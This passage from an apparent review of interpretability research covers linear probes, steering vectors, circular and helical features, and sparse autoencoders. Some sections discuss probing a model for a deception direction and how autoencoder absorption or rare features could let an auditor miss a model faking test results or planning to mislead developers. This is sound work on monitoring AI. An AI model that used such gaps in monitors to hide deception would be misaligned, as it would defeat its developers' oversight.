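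Linear decoding also needs more dimensions. The classical bound of about k·log(m/k) dimensions, for m features with at most k active at once, allows any decoder. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions, d, must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and that k²·log m is enough. The lower bound applies only when k is small compared with m, so the example below uses a million features with ten active at a time.

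| Decoder | Bound on d | Value for m = 1,000,000 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | k·log(m/k) is enough | about 115 |
| Linear | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary | about 500 |
| Linear | k²·log m is enough | about 1,400 |

These values leave out constant factors, which can be large. The proof that k²·log m dimensions are enough uses random directions and needs about 4k²·ln(m)/ε² dimensions to keep every reading within ε of the truth. With ε = 0.5, just enough to tell an absent feature from one at full strength, a million features with ten active at once would need about 22,000 dimensions. The number of features active at once matters far more than the total number. Adding a second million features would take only about 1,100 more dimensions, while allowing twenty active features instead of ten would raise the requirement to about 88,000.

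The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference adds up in the same direction. Usually, some of the interference cancels out. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and ten active features of strength 1, the typical error in a reading is √10/64, or about 0.05. With a hundred active features, it is about 0.16, and around 700 of a million absent features would still give a reading above 0.5 on any one input. Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and an activation function to the probe doesn't greatly increase the number of features it can handle, so a single neuron in the next layer can't easily get around the problem either.

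A network could therefore satisfy the strong linear representation hypothesis even if some linear probes fail on it. When a linear probe does work well for a concept, it shows both that the concept is stored linearly and that the rest of the activations interfere little enough, on the inputs tested, for a single dot product to recover it.

### Where directions are missing or unreliable

Some factual relations are much more linear than others. In earlier work, a single linear map from countries to their largest cities worked for over 80% of countries, but one from stars to their constellations worked for under 30% of stars. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training data. For each of 25 relations, they fitted a map Wh + b from h, the activation vector for the subject ("Miles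 Davis") at a middle layer, to the final vector from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activation vector and counted how often this made the model give another subject's answer, such as "guitar".

This score correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often subject and object occurred together in the training data. Average scores exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. The point in training at which a model passed its threshold made little difference.

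The finding is a correlation observed in three models, and some rarer relations had good linear maps too. Merullo and colleagues also leave open whether common concepts are more linear or only easier to find with current methods. And a linear map from one vector to another isn't the same as a direction for a single concept. Even so, the finding weakens the case that linearity is a general fact about how language models store what they know. The relations a researcher is likely to think of first are often common ones, so testing only those would make linearity look more widespread than it is.

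Steering vectors also fail more often than the famous demonstrations suggest. The main study is *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). According to the summary in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the study found that steering works on average for many behaviours but has no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs, and that some behaviours can't be steered at all. Vectors also transfer poorly when the prompts change, which is direct evidence that a direction may not keep its effect across contexts.

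Braun studied what makes steering reliable, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Each steering vector was the average difference in activations between answers that matched a behaviour and answers that didn't. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) point in very different directions, and their average, (0.1, 0.3), is about 72 degrees away from both. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

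Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour, and suggests that many of these representations are nonlinear. The Othello result allows another explanation. A dataset labelled with one behaviour might mix several features, each with its own direction, and the average of those directions would then steer badly even though each feature was linear. The disagreement among the differences is consistent with both explanations.

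Braun also found that seven styles of prompt produced steering vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. This counts against the idea that a behaviour has a single direction. It also means that finding a vector that steers a model is weak evidence that the vector is a unit the model itself uses.

A linear feature found in one model may not exist in a larger one. Researchers found a truthfulness direction in each of three sizes of Llama 2 by examining each model separately. *Beyond the Black Box* mentions a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold in either all or none of the models with the same output distribution. A larger model normally makes different predictions from a smaller one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear feature will survive an increase in scale.

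### What follows for a concept nobody has tested

A safety researcher who wants to know whether a new model represents its own deception along a direction has good reason to try a linear probe first. Researchers have found linear structure for enough abstract concepts, in enough models, that finding some for deception would not be surprising. But the evidence is not strong enough to assume it exists. A figure like 26 out of 27 is a poor guide to the odds because it comes mostly from tests of grammar and vocabulary in a model's final layer.

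The evidence for a deception direction depends on what the researcher means by deception. "This sentence is false", "this character is lying" and "I am telling the user something I believe to be false" are different features, and finding a direction for one doesn't show that the others have one. Training data contain many stories about liars but presumably far fewer examples of a language model misleading its developers. If the frequency effect that Merullo and colleagues found for facts also applies to these concepts, which is a guess, the feature that matters most for safety would be the least likely of the three to be linear.

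Lying could also be represented like colour in Othello. A model lies when it asserts a claim it disbelieves or denies one it believes. If a layer stores only the assertion and the belief, each along its own direction, a linear probe for lying will fail there for the same reason the colour probe failed. A later layer might compare the two and store the result along another direction, but only if the comparison is useful to the model. A researcher would do better to probe for assertion and belief separately, at several layers, before concluding that the model doesn't represent lying. If a probe succeeds, the next step is to edit the activations along the matching representation vector, on inputs unlike those used to find it, and see whether the model's answers change.

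## Do circular and curved features refute the linear picture?

Days of the week are the best-studied concept that does not fit on a single direction. Suppose a model places day k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) in some plane of its activation space, counting Monday as day 0:

| Day | k | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
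| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a probe along that direction can't separate them. It also can't separate Wednesday from Saturday, or Thursday from Friday. Two directions together separate all seven days.

One direction can be enough to label seven points. The second coordinate has a different value for each day, but from lowest to highest the days run Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday, which is useless for working with a calendar. If the model also represents moments between the days, such as late on Monday, then along any direction some different moments have the same value.

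Calendar arithmetic shows what the second dimension is good for. Adding b days means turning the point (x, y) through an angle θ = 2πb/7:

$$x' = x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

To find the day four days after Friday, x and cos θ are both −0.90, and y and sin θ are both −0.43. The new point is (0.81 − 0.19, 0.39 + 0.39), or (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday. The rotation needs no extra step to go past Sunday, but each new coordinate depends on both old ones.

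### Finding the circles and testing whether models use them

A plane in activation space might contain two unrelated one-dimensional features. To rule this out, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a multidimensional feature as irreducible unless some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, a and b, that are either statistically independent or never active together. Independence means that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), which is roughly true of latitude and longitude. Dog breeds are never active together if each text mentions only one. The coordinates of the weekday circle, for example, aren't independent, because a first coordinate of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the second.

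Real activations never meet such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores to measure how closely they come. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line, which should be low for an irreducible feature.

Engels and colleagues found candidates with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder that described the circle with two latents would need both active for most days, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Learning many latents that point at different parts of the circle incurs a lower penalty. The team therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the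 twentieth century in order around circles. In the larger Mistral 7B, they found the days and the months.

The scores helped produce a shortlist but weren't enough to determine which features were irreducible. For GPT-2's weekdays, one coordinate gave at least 0.95 bits of information about the other, but the narrow band still held 47.5% of the points. Among 1,000 groups of latents, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the two scores differently moved the months down to 105th.

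The stronger evidence comes from interventions. Engels and colleagues gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of a weekday and a number from one to seven, and 144 similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, even though it has the circles.

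For Mistral and Llama, they then edited the day that the model had read:

1. They reduced the activation vector at the day's token to the five directions along which it varied most across prompts.
2. They fitted a linear probe from those five numbers to the day's position on the circle.
3. They moved the point for one day, such as Monday, to the position of another, such as Friday.
4. They set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all prompts, and let the model finish its answer.

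In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about Friday, and it usually worked better than replacing all five main directions. Since the fourth step erased all other information distinguishing the days at that token, the circle alone must have carried most of the information the later layers used. This is a more demanding test than ordinary steering, which leaves the original information in place.

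Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and concluded from Mistral's answers that the model encodes the day in the angle. They then repeated the edits with the plane that the autoencoder had found without any labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, these edits were somewhat weaker than those made with the fitted probe, shifting the difference between the two answers' scores to −2.01 instead of −2.58. But at layer 6, the probe fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect (0.03), while the autoencoder's plane still worked (−2.32). The circle is therefore unlikely to be just a product of fitting a circular probe.

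It's less clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret, and they don't know whether that is because few exist, most have more than two dimensions, or people fail to recognise them.

### Why a circle can still count as linear

The first version of the paper, from 2024, was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. In response, Olah wrote a piece for Anthropic that distinguished being linear from being one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues agreed that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a plane, which is a low-dimensional linear subspace, and changed "linear" in the title to "one-dimensionally linear".

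The change to the mathematics is small. Instead of multiplying one direction by one strength for each feature, Engels and colleagues write the activation vector as

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is a short list of numbers for feature i, such as the two coordinates of a weekday, and $V_i$ is a matrix with one column for each number. The planes or other subspaces of different features still have to be nearly perpendicular, just as single directions did.

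Olah's condition that a more intense feature must have a longer vector restricts the shapes a feature can take. Moving outwards from the origin through a point on the circle should mean more of the same day, while changing the day should mean changing the angle. The evidence from Mistral fits this well, as its answers followed the angle. In the groups of latents, the distance from the centre also varied with intensity, so the shape was closer to a cone than a circle. This is weaker evidence, since anything an autoencoder rebuilds from a single latent has to lie on a ray.

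Olah objected to describing the same circle as a collection of one-dimensional features, one ray for each day, because there would be infinitely many rays and no reason to prefer seven of them. He suggested looking at intermediate values. If midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, a single continuous feature is the more natural description. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in Mistral, where activations for "very early on Tuesday" lay towards Monday and those for "very late on Tuesday" lay towards Wednesday.

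Circular features refute the claim that every feature has one dimension, but not the claim that features add together. Olah expected most interpretability work to carry over to multidimensional features with little change. Circular features do make it harder to list all of a model's features, because the natural entry would be the whole circle, and a tool that reports single directions would also have to group the ones that belong together.

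Numbers have a more elaborate shape. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers below 100. They found that each number has a position along a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a generalised helix. On the circle that repeats every 10, the number 37 is seven tenths of the way round. Adding 25 moves it another half turn, to two tenths past the start, which corresponds to 2, the last digit of 62.

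Restoring only the fitted helix for a number in GPT-J recovered most of the effect of restoring its whole activation vector (7.21 against 8.34, measured by the score of the correct answer). Restoring the nine main directions of variation had an effect of 6.13, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. But the nine directions did better than the helix for division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the helix doesn't capture everything the model stores about numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw the helix right after GPT-J's first layer, although Lee and colleagues list it as a finding about the final layer. The helix uses more dimensions than the weekday circle but still lies in a small linear subspace, so it too is compatible with features that add.

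### Recurrent networks that store order as size

Small recurrent networks are a harder case for the linear picture. They read a sequence one token at a time and keep all their memory of it in a single vector, the state. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained one type, the GRU, to read up to nine random tokens from a set of thirty and then repeat them. Networks of every size learned to do this, repeating 95% to 100% of sequences without error.

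The smallest networks stored a token along the same direction wherever it occurred and encoded its position in the sequence by the size of the vector. Suppose there are only two tokens, A with direction (1, 0) and B with direction (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence ABA becomes (1.01, 0.1). To repeat it, the network outputs the token with the largest entry, A, and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). B now has the largest entry, so the network outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.1). This leaves (0.01, 0), so the last token is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

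No linear probe can read the second token in this example. The states BBA, BAA, ABA and AAB lie on a line, because their two coordinates always add up to 1.11. Their first coordinates are 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 and 1.10, so the second token is B, A, B and then A along the line, but a linear probe's score can change sign at most once.

Csordás and colleagues tested three accounts of how the real networks store a sequence. Each position might have its own linear subspace, or each pair of neighbouring tokens might have one, or the network might use the onion. For each account, they learned an edit that should change one or more tokens and counted how often the network then produced exactly the intended sequence:

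| Entries in the state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the onion explains the networks with 48 and 64 entries. Linear edits for pairs work nearly every time in networks with at least 256 entries, and so do linear edits for single positions in networks with at least 512. The onion edit also works on these large networks, even though they store positions linearly. Csordás and colleagues think the edit can imitate the way a large network closes off parts of its state in sequence. A successful onion edit is therefore not enough to show that a network uses an onion, and the evidence that the small networks use one also depends on linear edits failing on them.

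The onion violates Olah's condition about intensity. A model that represents Tuesday more strongly is still representing Tuesday, whereas making the vector for A ten times larger moves A to another place in the sequence. Looking for planes instead of lines doesn't separate the positions, because they all share the same directions. Csordás and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to read the whole sequence at once from the 64-entry networks. Both kinds failed, but probes that removed one token at a time worked.

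It is uncertain how far this extends to language models. An onion only suits memories that a network reads back in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, the networks behind current language models. Part of their explanation is that the network lacks space for the nearly 300 separate directions it would otherwise need for its combinations of token and position. They suggest that large language models face similar pressure because they handle so many features. But networks of the same small size stored the sequence linearly when their outputs weren't fed back to them as input during the repetition. So a shortage of space isn't enough to produce an onion, and the network also needs a way to remove the layers one at a time. The result refutes the strong hypothesis as a law about all neural networks, but it gives only a weak reason to expect onions in a large transformer.

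### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, adding a fixed vector moves the activations off it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and averaged the activation vectors at layer 28 for questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages. To move the model from one answer to another, they tried 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line between the same two endpoints.

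Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order from Monday to Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any of the days. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how much the output probabilities differed from those the model produces without edits. On weekdays the total difference was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line, and on ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. Averaged over the four tasks, the difference was 2.8 times as large for the straight line as for the curve.

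The circular shape alone doesn't fully explain the jumps. On the ideal circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday still passes the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order, but its midpoint is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, so the signal for any one day is weak there. The jumps probably occur because Llama's curve bends through more than two dimensions. If each day also has some component of its own, the midpoint contains half of Monday's and half of Thursday's but none of Tuesday's. Olah warned in 2024 that such curves might be more complicated than they look in their clearest two-dimensional picture, and that apparent noise around them might matter.

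Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path through the model's ordinary output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations followed a path that curved much like the fitted one. For weekdays, the fitted curve matched the path with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. These results make it harder to dismiss the curve as an arbitrary way of joining the averages.

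The method requires researchers to know a concept's values and their order beforehand. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) replaced this information with a small network that learns distances between activations from the model's outputs. On the same four tasks, its paths were more natural than the earlier ones for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages. The weekday result rests on only 49 distinct facts in many paraphrases. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because the new edits replaced the whole activation vector, while the earlier methods changed only 64 dimensions of it. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a curved approximation is useful, not that the model contains a true smooth surface.

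### Which conclusions from probes and steering survive

A linear probe can still detect a single value of a circular feature. A probe along the direction for Tuesday reads 1 on Tuesday, 0.62 on Monday and Wednesday, and below zero on the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Tuesday. A probe can also detect the weekend, because a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but it can't detect "Monday or Thursday" in the same plane, because those days aren't neighbours. A successful linear probe is therefore still good evidence that the information is there, though it doesn't show that the concept has only one dimension. A monitor built on the probe doesn't become less accurate if the concept turns out to be circular.

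Curved features are a bigger problem for steering. Suppose researchers subtract Monday from Tuesday to get a vector for "one day later". On the ideal circle this is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Monday gives Tuesday, and adding it twice gives a point closest to Wednesday, but no multiple of it gives a point closest to Thursday. Adding it to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, so it moves Friday back a day. An edit can therefore work on the examples used to find it and have the opposite effect elsewhere, even if the model represents the concept in an orderly way. This could explain some of the unreliable steering that Braun studied, though nobody has shown that those behaviours lie on curves.

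Curved features cause fewer problems when researchers only want to reach a particular end point. In the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, the straight and curved paths start and finish at the same activations and differ only in between. A developer who wants an intermediate setting, such as a somewhat more cautious model, therefore has more to worry about than one who wants to switch a behaviour on or off. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that straight lines aren't the universal "atoms" of these networks but still recommends methods based on directions as useful tools with known limits.

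No concept that safety researchers worry about has yet been found to be curved. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, concepts such as refusal, honesty and deception appear only among the linear findings. The nonlinear findings concern days, months, numbers, the periodic table, token position, handwritten digits and the word "an". Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion for future work, and say it is unclear whether curves are the right way to describe them.

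This pattern is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks, because researchers have used different methods on the two groups of concepts. Studies of refusal or honesty usually compare examples with the behaviour to examples without it. The difference between the two averages is always a single direction, whatever the shape in between. The studies that found curves used concepts with many values in a known order, and there is no agreed order for kinds of deception. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers who don't try nonlinear alternatives can't rule out that those would work better.

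Quantities with many grades, such as a model's confidence that it is being tested, are probably the most likely to be represented as curves. Researchers could check by collecting activations at five or six levels of confidence instead of two. If the averages for the middle levels lie well away from the line between the extremes, a probe trained only on the extremes may misread the uncertain cases. An onion representation would be harder to detect, since even flexible probes failed on the small recurrent networks until they removed the tokens one by one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to certify a model as safe shouldn't search only for the formats that current tools can find.

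## Does feature splitting show that features are artefacts of the tool?

When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one. Bricken and colleagues first reported this and called it feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from Bricken and colleagues. A small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a format that writes computer data as a string of letters and digits. A larger autoencoder had three: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

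Splitting would be harmless if the model really had three features and the small dictionary had room for only one latent. But splitting has no obvious stopping point. A dictionary with one latent for every activation vector in its training data could rebuild each vector with a single active latent, yet it would explain nothing about the model. If the number and kind of latents depend mainly on the size of the dictionary, they may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

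### How the sparsity penalty favours combinations

Smith's coloured shapes show how an autoencoder can go wrong even when the right answer is known. The sparsity penalty favours nine latents for the combinations over six for the separate colours and shapes, because the total activation strength for a red square falls from 2 to 1.41. Many newer autoencoders limit the number of active latents instead of their total strength. This widens the gap, since a red square activates two latents when colour and shape are separate and one when they are combined.

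The advantage of combined latents grows with the number of properties. If objects also varied in size and texture, each would activate 4 separate latents, or 2 if each latent combined two properties. But twenty colours and twenty shapes need 40 separate latents or 400 combined ones, so only a large dictionary has room for the combinations. If a model handles colour and shape separately, a larger dictionary could therefore describe it less accurately.

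If we add just one latent, for "red square", to the original six, describing a red square with the fewest active latents requires only the new one. The "red" latent is still active on red circles and red triangles, but not on red squares. Chanin and colleagues studied this effect in 2024 and called it absorption, because the specific latent covers some of the inputs that the general one would otherwise cover.

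*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the model represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, a starts-with-L direction and a lion direction. If the second latent points along the lion direction, both latents have to be active, and the sparsity penalty is 2. If it points halfway between the two directions, it can represent "lion" alone, with a penalty of 1.41. The dictionary contains two latents in either case, so absorption doesn't require a larger dictionary here.

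Absorption matters to an auditor, who would normally take an inactive latent to mean that the property is absent. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for deceiving the user and another for faking test results, and the second has absorbed part of the first, so the general latent stays inactive when results are faked. If 400 out of 1,000 deceptive answers involve faked results, an auditor who watches only the general latent misses 40% of the deception. The latent's label wouldn't show this gap, because people write labels from texts on which a latent *is* active, and all of those would be deceptive. The missed cases are also likely to be common ones, because giving those their own latents most reduces the number of latents the autoencoder has to activate.

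The model still has the information. In the example, the activation vector for "lion" still has a component of 1 along the starts-with-L direction, and a linear probe would read it correctly. Absorption is a fault in the autoencoder, not evidence against the feature.

### Do larger dictionaries contain the smaller ones?

If features are real, dictionaries of different sizes should at least be compatible with one another. Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of indivisible parts. They used eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

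The first test moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the combined dictionary is representing the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace an old one. Cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions) predicted the outcome fairly well. For GPT-2, latents tended to improve the reconstruction if their similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

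Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with the smallest dictionary. One of them was active on "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher.

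A realist can easily accept that small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. It is harder for a realist to accept that larger dictionaries also merge old latents, as well as adding new ones and subdividing old ones. Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues examined the merging by training a second autoencoder on the latents of the first. This meta-autoencoder was trained to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from a few of its own 2,304 directions, and it used about four per latent. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20%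 for random guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size.

This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that they are nothing more than those parts, because the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. GPT-2 might have a separate direction for Einstein that lies fairly close to the ones for science and Germany because the topics are related. The meta-autoencoder also favours sparse descriptions, so its parts may not be indivisible either. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They conclude that no single dictionary size finds them, though they didn't test the very large dictionaries that companies have trained.

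### Do the same latents come back?

Another way to test realism is to train an autoencoder of the same size again. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order. They changed only the seed, the number that sets the random starting weights. They then paired latents between the two autoencoders to maximise overall similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less).

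Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Training more autoencoders on Pythia slowly increased the proportion of latents with a match. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Unmatched latents can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The latent assigned to it in the second autoencoder had a similarity to it of 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. An auditor who trained only the second autoencoder might never learn that a latent for these country names could be found.

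The amount of overlap between training runs depends on the method. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older design, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable. Longer training also increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the training objective, which has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. If they are right, the disagreement could be a failure of training. A realist can accept that explanation more easily than the finding that overlap fell as dictionaries grew.

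Some latents also recur far more reliably than others, which an average overlap doesn't show. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, meaning a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but few latents were close to it. Many had a match in almost every other autoencoder, and a smaller group had a match in almost none.

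Descriptions of the unstable latents (those that recurred in at most 5% of runs) mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones (those that recurred in at least 95%). Descriptions of stable latents were much more likely to mention phrases. Because unstable latents were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Switching off the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions of the next word. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new dictionary mostly from stable latents pooled across runs, and after brief tuning it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

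The unstable latents pointed in different directions across runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. To see how this can happen, suppose the activations are spread evenly over a plane. One autoencoder might cover it with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can rebuild every point in the plane from at most two active latents, with the same average penalty. But the nearest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latents would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

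Gerasimov and colleagues also made artificial data with known true features. When those features lay in a low-dimensional region, the autoencoders recovered the region but not the individual features. This shows that autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn different features even when a correct list of features exists. In GPT-2, the shared region took up roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing that a latent lies in it doesn't narrow down the latent's meaning much.

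### Autoencoders on random networks and random autoencoders

A latent with a clear meaning looks like a discovery about the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, which erased everything the models had learned, and then trained autoencoders on them. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled latent and used that description to judge where the latent was active.

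In many cases, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models and narrower for the largest. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual vector, and the descriptions then did little better than chance.

The likely reason is that different words still produce different activations in a random network. If "lease" always enters the network as the same vector, it leaves a recognisable trace in later layers, and an autoencoder can find a latent for it. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different words activated each latent. In later layers, latents from trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those from random models mostly responded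 to one or a few. Autoencoders may therefore find learned features in trained models, but a high average interpretability score doesn't show that they have. The original one-layer experiments by Bricken and colleagues aren't affected in the same way, because their scores did distinguish trained from random models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained language model but keeps parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. In one version, the latents' directions never change. In another, the encoder never changes, which largely fixes what activates each latent. In a third, the directions can move during training, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The main tests used Gemma 2 2B and 73,728 latents. The editing score below measures whether changing latents can change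 one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about it.

| Version | Variance explained (JumpReLU design) | Editing score (BatchTopK design) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The third version also nearly matched the trained autoencoder on interpretability (0.88 against 0.90). When Korznikov and colleagues used the single best latent to detect a concept such as sentiment, even fixed random directions did as well as trained ones in one setting (0.70 for both). They suggest that in a dictionary this large, some latent will match almost any concept by chance.

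The least random version gives the closest match. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn 37 degrees from its random start, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to that start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The directions can therefore learn a great deal while staying "near" their random start. The versions with fully fixed parts are a cleaner test, and they explain much less of the activations. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of current evaluations, and explicitly not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

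Their other experiment is more worrying for users of autoencoders. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered almost none of them, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

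The classical bound of k·log(m/k) gives about 101 dimensions for these numbers, ignoring constants, and the experiment used only 100. But the success of TopK in the easier setting shows that the true directions can be recovered there, and the other designs had the same information. Safety researchers should worry most about the rare features, which were the ones the autoencoders missed in this experiment, because a plan to mislead developers would probably be active on very few inputs.

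### Could splitting reflect something real?

One reply is that concepts come in hierarchies. "Dog" and "greyhound" can both be features, and a small dictionary might contain only "dog" while a larger one also contains "greyhound". Splitting would then be a sign that the autoencoder is working, and it would be a mistake to expect one flat list of features.

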